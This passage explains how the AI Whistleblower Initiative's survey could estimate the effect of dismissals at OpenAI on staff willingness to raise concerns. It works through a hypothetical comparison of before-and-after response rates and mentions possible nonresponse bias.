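The AI Whistleblower Initiative's survey may eventually separate these attitudes better than the Movchan poll did. If the Initiative collected answers before and after 1 October, it could estimate how the dismissals affected people's willingness to speak up. For example, if the share of respondents willing to raise a concern fell from 60% to 45% at OpenAI and from 60% to 55% at the other companies, the dismissals might account for about 10 points of OpenAI's 15-point drop. The true effect could be larger, because the employees who had become most afraid might not have answered.
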